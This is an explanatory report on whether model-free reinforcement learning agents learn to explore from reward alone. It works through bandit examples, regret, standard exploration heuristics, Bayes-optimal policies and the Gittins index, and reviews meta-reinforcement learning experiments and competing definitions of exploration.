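# Whether model-free reinforcement learning learns to explore without being told to

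## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) return a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find out that something else works better, so it also has to explore, which means trying actions partly to learn from them. Designers have mostly written rules for exploring into the agent by hand. The question here is whether an agent can learn to explore from reward alone.

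In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) placed an agent in randomly generated mazes that it saw only through camera images. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, with a penalty of 0.04 for every time step and 0.001 for bumping into a wall. It had two attempts at each maze, with the walls and target in the same places, before moving to a new maze with the target somewhere else. Its memory carried over between the two attempts but not between mazes. The best plan is to search the maze efficiently on the first attempt, remember where the target was, and walk straight to it on the second. But the agent gets no reward for looking down an unvisited corridor, and it loses 0.04 for each step it spends doing so. The question is whether an agent trained on many such mazes will still learn to search first.

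The maze is not quite a pure case, because an agent that never searches will also rarely collect the reward of 1 on its first attempt. Searching therefore sacrifices little immediate reward. In purer cases, an agent that explores gives up reward now and benefits only later.

### Reward, return and "model-free"

A policy is the rule by which the agent acts: given what it has observed, how probable is each action? For an agent with memory, "what it has observed" can include everything since it entered the maze. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of rewards from the present step onward, each shrunk according to how far off it is:

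G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts as 0.86, and one that arrives 17 steps from now counts as 0.84. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy gives a rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/T suits an agent expected to run for about T steps, so 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps.

Discounting matters for exploration because the benefit of exploring comes late. Duan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in mazes where one attempt could last 250 steps. At that discount factor, a reward 250 steps away counts for only 0.08 of its full value. The credit horizon is how far back a reward can still strengthen the action that made it possible. It is set by the discount factor and the point at which the training procedure stops adding up rewards.

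"Model-free" describes the training. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, draw the line this way: a model-based method learns a model of the environment (which action leads where, and what it pays) and derives its behaviour from that, while a model-free method learns the behaviour without one. It can do so in two ways, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains: by learning the policy directly, or by way of a value function, an estimate of how much return to expect. Q-learning is a standard example of the second. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s, and after every step it corrects that estimate:

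Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Methods that learn the policy directly make an action more probable when the return that follows it is better than usual.

Neither procedure contains a term for the information the agent gains. A planner with a good model could in principle calculate in advance what information would be worth. A model-free trainer makes no such calculation, so if it strengthens exploration, that is because more reward tended to follow when the agent explored.

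### Episodes and lifetimes

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to end. A lifetime is all the time an agent spends in one task with its memory intact, usually many episodes. In the maze, a lifetime is two episodes. For each new lifetime, the trainer draws a new task from the task distribution, the set of possible tasks with their probabilities.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use "lifetime" in the sense just given, with "trial" as a synonym, and *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "lifetime" in the same way. Duan and colleagues use only "trial". Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, call the whole lifetime an "episode" and a single choice within it a "trial". DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale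 Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, likewise divide each "episode" into several "trials", and note in a footnote that this reverses the earlier convention. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, use "task block".

The confusion over the word "episode" persists. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a grid crossed by an invisible path. An agent that steps off the path falls and returns to the start, but the path changes only when a new "episode" begins. That "episode" includes all the falls, so this report would call it a lifetime. The grid is also a good example of risky exploration, because trying an unknown square risks a fall, and the agent gains nothing from the fall unless it remembers it. The safest way to tell what an original paper means by "episode" is to check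 when the agent's memory resets.

### Bandits and regret

Exploration is easier to study by itself without the walls, the camera and the walking, which leaves the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a room with k gambling machines, called arms, and an agent with a fixed number of pulls. Arm i pays 1 with probability pᵢ and otherwise 0, and the agent does not know the probabilities. There is no charge for a pull, but each one uses up a chance to pull a better arm. Each pull is an episode, and the full run of pulls on one set of machines is a lifetime.

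On every pull, the agent must choose whether to exploit, which means taking the arm that looks best so far, or explore, which means taking one it knows less about. Stanford's *Exploration & Meta-Exploration*, a set of course slides, compares this to choosing between a favourite restaurant and a new one. How much the agent should explore depends on how many pulls remain. With a thousand left, settling on the wrong arm could lose a lot of reward, so it is worth using a few pulls to learn more about the other arms. Exploring doesn't help on the last pull, because the agent has no later choice in which to use what it learns.

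A greedy policy always takes the arm with the highest estimated immediate reward, so a few unlucky pulls can leave it stuck on a worse arm. Suppose arm A gives a reward with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.5. The agent pulls each once, and only B gives a reward. If the agent started out treating every reward probability as equally likely, its estimate for an arm with w rewards in n pulls is (w + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The greedy policy now pulls B and keeps pulling it unless B's estimate falls below 1/3. Even in an endless game, there is about an 85 percent chance that this never happens and the agent never pulls A again.

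Regret puts a number on this. It is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Wang and colleagues write it, for T pulls, as

R = Σ (μ* − μₐ)

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μₐ that of the arm the agent pulled, and the sum runs over all T pulls. An agent stuck on arm B loses 0.3 per pull, or 30 over a hundred pulls. An agent that tries B ten times and then stays with A loses 3. Regret charges for too much exploring as well as for too little, since each pull of a worse arm counts the same whatever the reason for it. For a given set of machines the best possible total is fixed, so maximising expected reward over a lifetime and minimising regret come to the same thing.

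### The usual answers, written by hand

The simplest remedy is **epsilon-greedy**, which takes the arm that looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random arm with probability ε. Some versions start with a large ε and shrink it over time. The weakness of this method is that its random pulls ignore what has been learned about each arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a case with three arms, where the first looks best, the second is almost certainly bad, and the third is uncertain. Epsilon-greedy explores the second as often as the third.

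**Upper confidence bound (UCB)** methods give each arm credit for being little known. The version that Duan and colleagues use for comparison pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + c√(2 log t / n)

where t counts all pulls, n counts the pulls of that arm, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. Take c = 1 and the hundredth pull of a two-armed bandit. One arm has paid 63 times in 90 pulls and scores 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02. The other has paid 3 times in 9 and scores 0.33 + 1.01, about 1.35, so it gets the next pull. As its count goes up the bonus shrinks, and unless its payoffs improve the method soon goes back to the first arm.

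**Thompson sampling**, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over how good each arm might be. At every pull it draws one value from each arm's distribution, takes the arm with the highest value, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. If each arm returns 0 or 1 and all success rates are considered equally likely at the start, an arm's distribution after w successes in n pulls is Beta(w + 1, n − w + 1). A poorly known arm has a wide distribution, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high, while an arm that has failed fifty times almost never gets a high value. Exploration therefore fades as evidence comes in, without a preset schedule.

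None of the three is exactly optimal over a limited number of pulls. The Gittins index is an exactly optimal rule for bandits with discounted reward.

In larger environments, where an agent may never see the same situation twice, designers more often change the reward. A **novelty bonus** pays the agent extra for unfamiliar situations. One popular form, random network distillation, uses a fixed network h with random weights and a second network f that trains to reproduce h's output on the situations the agent meets. The agent then receives

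reward + β‖f(s) − h(s)‖

with β setting the strength of the bonus. Where the agent has been often, f has learned to match h and the bonus is close to zero; somewhere new, the mismatch is large. The drawback is that the agent is now optimising something other than the task. Beck and colleagues point out that such a bonus changes which policy is best, and that designers can counter this by shrinking it to zero as training goes on.

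In every one of these methods a person decided that the agent should explore, and roughly how.

### Two loops and two kinds of exploration

The alternative is to let training produce exploration. This is one aim of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns to adapt within each new one. Learning then happens at two speeds. The outer loop is the training that changes the network's weights over many lifetimes. The inner loop is the trained network's adaptation within one lifetime, while its weights stay fixed.

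A network with fixed weights can still learn because it has memory. At each step, the agent of Duan and colleagues receives the new observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag for whether the episode has ended. These inputs change the internal activity that the network carries forward. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes model-free training of the weights as the outer loop and learning through the network's activation dynamics as the inner loop. In the first bandit experiment by Wang and colleagues, the outer loop ran for 20,000 lifetimes of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new bandits, so any improvement between the first pull and the hundredth came from the inner loop.

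Each loop needs its own kind of exploration, and conflating the two causes much confusion. In within-lifetime exploration, the policy itself gathers information. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that opens every cabinet in an unfamiliar kitchen to see where things are. Training-time exploration is the variety of behaviour that the outer loop needs to find better policies. If the robot never opens a cabinet during training, the outer loop cannot reinforce doing so.

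Exploration during training usually comes from randomness. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours unpredictable choices, and lowered its weight from 1.0 to 0 over training. Rentschler and Roberts collected all their training data with uniformly random actions. Neither group specified which arm was worth exploring or when to stop exploring.

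The two can be hard to tell apart, as Beck and colleagues concede, because both loops use the same data. A random pull during training gives the outer loop more varied experience and also adds information about the current bandit to the agent's memory. The clearest way to separate them is to test the agent after training, with its weights frozen and any added randomness or bonus turned off.

### The question, stated exactly

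A model-free outer loop trains an agent, whose memory lasts for one lifetime, on tasks from some distribution. The only reward is the task's own, with no bonus for novelty or information. Randomness that helps the outer loop is allowed during training. The weights are then frozen and a new task is drawn. The question is whether the policy will spend early steps finding out which task it faces, even when some other action has a higher expected immediate reward, and then use what it found.

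Rentschler and Roberts ask nearly the same question, whether exploration can emerge from "a purely greedy objective". Their objective is greedy in that it has no exploration term, but the word can mislead because, in their main setting, the objective still includes reward from later episodes, which a greedy bandit policy ignores.

Model-free reinforcement learning can learn to explore without being told to only if two conditions hold. The first is that the task's Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total reward given only what the agent has observed, explores. The second, which can fail even when the first holds, is that the outer loop of training finds that policy, or one close to it, starting from a network that does not explore in this way.

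## Why an agent paid only for reward should learn to explore

The argument that reward alone can teach an agent to explore has five premises.

1. Tasks vary, and the best action in one task is not the best action in another.
2. The agent cannot see which task it faces. It can find out by acting, and the task then stays the same for long enough that the knowledge pays.
3. The policy has memory, so later actions can depend on what happened earlier in the lifetime.
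4. The return that training maximises includes the later rewards.
5. Training finds a policy close to the best one.

Duan and colleagues use the first four to motivate their method. They argue that as long as different tasks require different strategies, an agent with memory that trains for total reward over a whole lifetime has to act on its belief about which task it is in, and has to form that belief from everything it has observed so far.

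The first four premises describe the tasks, the policy's inputs and the quantity to be maximised. They are enough to work out on paper what the best policy does, without training a network. To conclude that a trained agent will do the same, we also need the fifth premise, which is about how well an optimiser works on a particular network and set of tasks.

### Two arms, one of them unknown

In a bandit with two arms, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. The other is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0, and its reward stays the same for the whole lifetime. Its expected reward is 0.45, so a greedy policy starts with the known arm. Those pulls reveal nothing about the other arm, so the policy never switches, and its total reward over T pulls is 0.5T.

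An exploring policy pulls the unknown arm first. If the arm pays 0.9, the agent stays with it, and if it pays 0, the agent goes back to the known arm. The first pull earns 0.45 on average. Each later pull earns 0.9 in half of all lifetimes and 0.5 in the other half, which averages 0.7. The total is

0.45 + 0.7(T − 1)

| Pulls in the lifetime | Never tries the unknown arm | Tries it first |
|---|---|---|
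| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 69.75 |

Trying the unknown arm lowers reward by 0.05 on average on the first pull and raises it by 0.2 on average on every later one, so it is worthwhile if the agent has at least two pulls. The agent should try it immediately, since each pull of delay loses another 0.2. Thompson sampling earns slightly less than it could here because it sometimes delays. At each pull it draws either 0.9 or 0 for the unknown arm, so it tries the arm only half the time and on average waits one pull longer than necessary.

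Even the best policy has some regret. An agent that knew the arm's payoff in advance would average 0.7 per pull. The exploring policy earns 0.25 less than this agent in total, however long the lifetime, while the greedy policy earns 0.2 less per pull, or 20 less over a hundred pulls.

For an endless lifetime with discount factor γ, the exploring policy earns 0.45 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ) and the greedy policy earns 0.5/(1 − γ), so exploring is better whenever γ is above 0.2. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a discount factor can be interpreted as the probability of living another step. Under that interpretation, the unknown arm is worth trying when the chance of getting another pull is above one in five.

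The example also shows why the argument needs each of the first four premises. A policy without memory must pull the unknown arm with the same probability q every time, whatever rewards that arm has given. Its average reward is 0.5 − 0.05q per pull, which is highest at q = 0, so an agent that cannot remember the result does best by never trying the arm.

Suppose instead that the agent has memory but training counts only the immediate reward. The comparison on each pull is then between 0.45 and 0.5, so the known arm is again the better choice. Any discount factor below 0.2 has the same effect.

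The task also has to persist from one pull to the next. Suppose the agent has a lifetime of two pulls, and before the second pull the unknown arm keeps its payoff with probability c and otherwise gets a new one at random. Trying the unknown arm first now earns 0.925 + 0.225c, against 1 for staying with the known arm, so exploring is better only if c is above one third. If the unknown arm's payoff were visible from the start, say from a coloured light on the machine, the agent would have no reason to use a pull to find it out.

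In the remaining case, tasks do not vary, so the second arm pays the same in every lifetime. If it always pays 0.9, the best policy pulls it every time, and if it always pays 0, the best policy never does. The weights can store either answer, so the trained agent has nothing left to find out. The outer loop still has to explore by trying the arm during training, but it can stop once the weights hold the answer. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about mazes. An agent trained in one maze learns the solution to that maze, while an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new ones.

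Variation between tasks gives the agent a reason to explore only if it changes what the agent should do. Suppose the second arm gives a reward of 0.9 in half of all lifetimes and 0.6 in the other half. If the second arm is better than the first in both cases, the agent gains nothing by learning which task it has. These are all predictions about the best policy, and Rentschler and Roberts have tested several of them on trained agents.

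### The belief as part of the state

In the two-arm example, the agent learns everything it needs from a single pull. Usually it learns a little at a time, so the mathematics has to account for partial knowledge.

The standard approach treats the unknown task as a partially observable problem, in which something the agent cannot see affects what happens to it. Here the hidden part is the task itself, which stays the same throughout a lifetime. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes how to turn this into an ordinary decision problem. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible tasks, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Adding the belief to the state gives the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and the policy that maximises expected reward in it is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original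 task distribution.

For a bandit, the value V(b) of holding belief b satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the expected payoff of arm a under the current belief b, o is a possible outcome of the pull, and b′ is the agent's belief after seeing o. A greedy policy is based only on r(b, a).

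The equation has no separate term for exploration. The value of information sits inside V(b′), because the action affects which belief the agent will hold next. An action that reveals nothing leaves the belief at b, and its second term is just γV(b). The value of the information from any other action is therefore

γ [ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) − V(b) ]

In a bandit this quantity is never negative. A fixed policy's expected reward is an average of what it would earn in each possible task, weighted by the belief, so its plot against the belief is a straight line. V(b) is the height of the highest such line at b, so the graph of V bends upwards. Before a pull, the average of the beliefs the agent might end up with equals its present belief. Because V bends upwards, its average over those later beliefs is at least its value at the present belief.

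In the two-arm example, suppose the agent's lifetime is endless and γ = 0.9. Its value is 9 if it is certain that the unknown arm is good and 5 if it is certain that the arm is bad. At even odds, its value under the best policy is 6.75. Pulling the unknown arm moves the agent to a value of 9 or 5 with equal chance, for an average of 7. The information is therefore worth 0.9 × (7 − 6.75) = 0.225, which is more than the 0.05 in immediate reward that the agent gives up to get it, so the agent should explore.

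The odds need not be even. If the unknown arm is good with probability p and n pulls remain, trying it is worthwhile when

p > 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4n)

With one pull left, p has to be above 0.56. With ten left, 0.11 is enough, and with a hundred, just over 0.012. The same formula shows that the Bayes-optimal policy sometimes never explores. If the arm is good in only one lifetime in a hundred and a lifetime lasts 50 pulls, the best policy never tries it. That policy misses a much better arm in the one lifetime where the arm is good, but it is still optimal, because "optimal" always means best on average over a particular task distribution.

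When the agent can also move around, its state includes its situation s as well as its belief. Murphy gives the equation for the case where the agent knows what each action pays but not where it leads:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and their probabilities are averages over the tasks the agent still considers possible. When there are few situations, the belief can be a table of counts. Suppose an action has led to the left room three times and the right room once, and the agent started with an imaginary count of one for each. It then predicts the left room with probability 4/6. If the action leads left again, that probability rises to 5/7.

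In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), the agent uses the solution by acting greedily in the real environment with respect to this value function. This is the best it can do given its prior belief. "Greedily" means something different here than in "greedy policy", because the value the agent maximises includes the value of what it will learn.

The equation is hard to solve. With ten situations, each additional step multiplies by ten the number of combinations of situation and belief that the agent might reach, so ten steps multiply it by ten billion. Murphy calls the exact problem computationally intractable, and much of the research on it concerns approximations.

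Control theorists had the central idea long before anyone trained neural networks this way. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) traces it to Feldbaum's 1960 work on the "dual effect", in which a control signal changes both the system and how much the controller can learn about the system's unknown parts. Feldbaum called the resulting approach dual control. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts it with ordinary adaptive control, which takes only past observations into account, while dual control also considers observations the controller has yet to make. A controller that uses its best estimates and ignores their uncertainty, as a greedy bandit policy does, does not explore and learns only by accident.

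Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, credit Martin (1967) with extending this to bandits and similar problems. The method finds the best policy by working out how the agent's beliefs will change with future observations. The name "Bayes-adaptive" comes from Duff (2002).

### The Gittins index

Bandits have a shortcut around the direct method that Kaelbling and colleagues describe. The direct method works backwards from the last pull and fills in a table with the value of every belief the agent could hold. The table grows exponentially with the number of pulls. Adding arms also makes it much larger, because it must cover every combination of results across the arms.

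In 1979 Gittins showed that the agent can consider each arm separately. The Gittins index of an arm about which the agent holds belief b is

G(b) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here τ is the number of pulls after which the agent gives the arm up. The agent need not fix τ in advance and can follow any stopping rule based on the arm's rewards so far, such as "stop after two failures in a row". The top of the fraction is the expected discounted reward up to the stopping point, and the bottom is the expected discounted number of pulls. The index is therefore the highest average reward per pull that the agent can get from this arm if it is free to quit. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state the theorem that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward.

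In the two-arm example, the best stopping rule for the unknown arm is to quit after one pull if it pays 0 and otherwise never to quit. This gives an index of

0.9 / (2 − γ)

At γ = 0 the index is 0.45, the arm's expected payoff. It rises to 0.82 at γ = 0.9 and 0.89 at γ = 0.99. The increase over 0.45 reflects the value of learning about the arm while being free to leave it. The known arm's index is 0.5 at every γ, and the two indices are equal at γ = 0.2, the same threshold as before.

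The index is exactly optimal only if an arm does not change while the agent pulls another and future rewards shrink by the same factor at every step. With a constant discount factor and an endless lifetime, the future always looks equally long, so the value of exploring an arm depends only on what the agent knows about it. In a lifetime with a fixed end, the future gets shorter with every pull. On the last pull, the index at γ = 0.99 is still 0.89 for the unknown arm and 0.5 for the known arm, so the agent would pull the unknown arm and lose 0.05 on average.

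Other methods can therefore beat the index over short lifetimes. On bandits with 50 arms and only ten pulls, Duan and colleagues measured an average total reward of 6.5 for the Gittins index, 6.6 for an upper confidence bound method and 6.8 for their trained network. They approximated the index, which may explain some of the gap.

### Where the agent keeps what it learns

An agent that explores has to store the results somewhere. Premise 3 assumes that it stores them in the network's memory. Another possibility is the weights, which the outer loop is already changing in response to reward. Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Vlad Mikulik, disagreed on the Alignment Forum about whether the weights could store these results.

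Hubinger argued that if acting well within a lifetime depends on learning during that lifetime, the policy has to do that learning itself, because the outer loop changes the weights only after the agent has acted. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik objected that this is not true of reinforcement learning in general: "If I want, I can make weight updates after every observation." Hubinger replied that even then, training cannot respond to an action until the agent has taken it and received the reward. Mikulik agreed but remained unconvinced that this explained why networks learn to learn.

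The objection is strong, because if the outer loop updates the weights after every pull, the result of the first pull can affect the second through the weights alone. Hubinger's timing argument shows only that no update can help with the action that produces the information. The first exploratory pull is such an action. The agent has not yet observed anything in this lifetime, so the tendency to explore must already be in the policy from training on earlier lifetimes.

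The weights are a poor place to store the result of the first pull. Suppose an agent with no memory uses Q-learning, correcting its estimate for an arm after each pull, with a discount factor of 0 to keep the numbers simple. Its estimate for the unknown arm starts at 0.45, the arm's average over many lifetimes. The agent pulls that arm once and gets 0.9. With a correction size α of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.495. That is still below the known arm's 0.5, so a greedy agent goes back to the known arm and gives up 0.4 on every pull.

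A larger α solves this but creates another problem. With α = 1, the estimate jumps to 0.9 or 0, which is exactly right for the current lifetime. But the next lifetime then starts from 0.9 or 0 instead of 0.45, even though the arm may have changed. An agent that starts from 0 has no reason to try the arm again. The estimate has to be both a slow average over all tasks and a fast record of the current one. A memory that resets at the start of each lifetime removes this conflict, because it can store what is true of the current task while the weights store what is true of all tasks.

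Mikulik preferred an explanation of this kind. To play a bandit well, an agent has to keep a running summary of each arm's rewards. Small gradient steps in the weights may be a poor way to do this, whereas a network's internal activity can change as much as necessary in a single step. Mikulik expected training on many bandits to produce a policy that learns within a lifetime, even if the outer loop updated the weights after every observation.

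Hubinger also argued more generally that if every good policy has to perform some operation to choose its action, the network has to perform it, because the training procedure acts too late. Mikulik followed the reasoning but doubted that anything that happens within a single step should be called "learning". Hubinger offered language modelling as a counterexample, since a model has to infer the writer's aim from the prompt before it can predict the next word. Mikulik agreed that this was a good point and that such a model does learn in the everyday sense of the word.

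The question does not arise for an agent tested with frozen weights, because any learning during the test must take place in its memory. That memory can be simple. In the two-arm example, the agent only needs to remember whether the unknown arm has given a reward. For a bandit whose arms independently give rewards of 0 or 1, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that the agent only needs to remember the number of successes and failures on each arm.

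### From the best policy to the trained one

Ortega and colleagues explain how model-free training can produce the Bayes-optimal policy even though the trainer never calculates the belief that policy acts on. The policy cannot observe which task the trainer has drawn, so it has to respond in the same way to every lifetime that has looked the same so far. The best response is the one that earns the most reward on average across those lifetimes.

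That average already reflects the correct probability that the arm is good. Suppose the unknown arm now gives a reward of 1 on 90 percent of pulls if it is good and 10 percent if it is bad, and nothing otherwise. If the agent tries the arm first in 1,000 training lifetimes, the arm is good in about 500 of them, and about 450 of those give a reward on the first pull. The arm is bad in the other 500 or so, and about 50 of those give a reward. The arm is therefore good in about 450 of the 500 lifetimes that begin with a reward, or 90 percent, which is also the figure Bayes' rule gives. A training algorithm that strengthens whatever earned the most after a first success therefore uses the correct probability, although no part of the system has calculated it.

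Ortega and colleagues give a model-free method based on this. A network with memory estimates the total future reward of each action, and the trainer corrects those estimates much as Q-learning does. The agent acts at random at first, and the trainer gradually makes it favour the actions with higher estimates, so the network has time to learn what the less promising actions lead to before the policy settles.

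Mikulik and colleagues describe the result as Bayes-optimal by construction if training fully succeeds. Binz and Schulz likewise say that the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy if training has converged to its optimum. Ortega and colleagues call this condition "a very strong assumption". They write that in practice, success depends on the network, its memory capacity, the optimiser and the set of tasks. In the worst case, when every history requires a different response, the number of responses the network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the lifetime.

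Learning to act is also harder than learning to predict, because an agent's actions determine the data it learns from. A network learning to predict coin tosses gets the same tosses whatever it predicts, but an agent has to improve using data collected by a policy that is not yet good. If the agent never pulls the unknown arm, it has no lifetimes from which to learn what to do afterwards. If it pulls the arm but has not yet learned to use the result, it earns 0.45 instead of 0.5, and training can steer it away from the arm before it learns.

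This is more serious for some tasks than for others. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on two-armed bandits with 20 pulls and found that they behaved in a way virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal policy. Duan and colleagues trained a network on 50-armed bandits with 500 pulls, and it earned clearly less reward than the Gittins index strategy, although the first four premises held there too.

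## What counts as exploring

Total reward measures how well a trained network plays a bandit, but not whether it explored. Whether it explored depends on the definition of exploring, and researchers use at least three.

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions to acquire information about the environment. Under a looser definition, an agent explores whenever it does not take the option that currently looks best, whatever its aim. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, found both definitions in use in neuroscience. Under the strictest definition, an agent explores when it gives up expected reward now to get more later. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, describe exploration as accepting choices that may be worse in the short term to gather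 information. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, likewise define exploration by its long-term benefit.

All three definitions fit the exploring policy in the two-arm example, where a known arm gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown arm is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0. The policy pulls the unknown arm first, which is informative, looks worse than pulling the known arm and yields 0.05 less reward on average. In other cases, only some of the definitions fit.

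### Where the definitions disagree

Random actions sometimes reveal something useful. In the three-armed example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, epsilon-greedy splits its non-greedy pulls evenly between the second arm, which is almost certainly bad, and the third, whose value is uncertain. All of these pulls count as exploration if exploring means not taking the best-looking arm, but none do if the agent has to be seeking information, because it chose between the two arms at random.

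A trained network has no stated aim, so we have to infer from its behaviour whether it is seeking information. Zajkowski and colleagues did this for people with a game called the Horizon Task. A player makes four forced pulls on two slot machines and then has either one free choice or six. The player knows the same amount at the first free choice either way, but new information is useful only if more choices follow. In some games, three of the forced pulls are on one machine and one is on the other, so the player knows less about the second machine. Players picked the less-known machine more often when they had six choices, which suggests that they wanted the information. In games with two forced pulls on each machine, they also picked the machine with the lower average more often when they had six choices, so their apparent randomness also increased when new information could be useful.

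The same comparison works for a trained agent that can tell how many pulls remain. If it is just as likely to try the unknown arm on the last pull as on earlier ones, it is acting on noise or on a wrong estimate of the arm's reward.

A greedy agent can also learn a lot by accident. Suppose the unknown arm gives a reward of 0.9 or 0.2 with equal probability. Its expected reward is now 0.55, above the known arm's 0.5, so a greedy policy tries it first and goes back to the known arm if the reward is 0.2. The policy learns everything an exploring agent would learn, and its average reward rises from 0.55 on the first pull to 0.7 on later ones. But it gives up no expected reward on the first pull, and it would make the same choice even if it could never use the result.

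This can happen in realistic problems too. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) studied problems such as choosing between two treatments when the better one depends on the patient. They proved that if patients vary enough, a greedy rule's regret grows as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms. Each treatment looks best for some patients, so the rule tries both on many different patients without giving anyone the treatment that looks worse. If patients vary too little, the rule sometimes keeps giving one treatment and never learns that the other is better for some of them.

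Thompson sampling is harder to classify. In the three-armed example, it picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which match each arm's probability of being the best. It therefore avoids the hopeless arm, but it never calculates how much information a pull would provide. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (2019) describes it as a more refined form of random exploration.

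This matters when the most informative arm cannot be the best one. In an example from Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, one of K ordinary arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0. An extra arm pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the best arm, so a payoff of 0.25 means that arm 2 is the best. Russo and Van Roy measure what a pull teaches by its information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief about which arm is best. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

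H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With ten ordinary arms, pulling the extra arm gains 3.32 bits of information, enough to identify the best arm, while pulling an ordinary arm gains 0.47 bits. But the extra arm's reward is never more than 0.5. Thompson sampling only picks arms that might be the best, so it never pulls the extra arm and makes 4.5 wrong pulls on average before it finds the best arm.

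A greedy policy does better. The extra arm's expected reward is 0.146, against 0.1 for each ordinary arm, so the greedy policy pulls it first, and that pull reveals the answer. To rule out this kind of luck, a test must give the informative arm a lower reward than the others, as in an experiment Wang and colleagues ran on trained networks.

An agent that has not yet found the target in a maze may search only because it has found no reward to exploit, so its behaviour after a success is better evidence of whether it explores. In Rentschler and Roberts's gridworld, reaching the goal in t steps earns 1/t, so an agent that has reached the goal can still gain by looking for a shorter route. Some of their agents found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

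An agent can also get information without giving up reward, as when someone reads restaurant reviews before ordering, an example from *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* (2026). And an agent can give up reward for information that it will never use. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of products, from which the customer picks a favourite. Showing every product is always best, so learning the customer's tastes can't improve a later choice. But an algorithm that puts enough weight on learning those tastes will hide the favourite to find out what comes second, then hide that as well.

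Defining exploration as giving up reward now for more later is too strict, since it leaves out exploration such as reading reviews. It is still the best standard for a test, because an agent that meets it is neither greedy nor merely curious.

### Making information cost reward

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, built pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent must give up reward to explore. In their bandit, one arm always gives the same reward, so the agent learns nothing by pulling it. The other arms' rewards vary from task to task and average 0. The fixed arm gives 0.5 in one version and 0 in the other. In both versions, the best plan for 100 pulls is to try the other arms and then stay with the best one. But trying an unfamiliar arm means giving up 0.5 on average in the first version and nothing in the second.

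Networks trained with Duan and colleagues' method explored well when exploring carried no penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, four of five training runs produced a network that pulled only the fixed arm and earned exactly 50. A researcher who had tested only the version without the penalty would have concluded that the method reliably teaches exploration.

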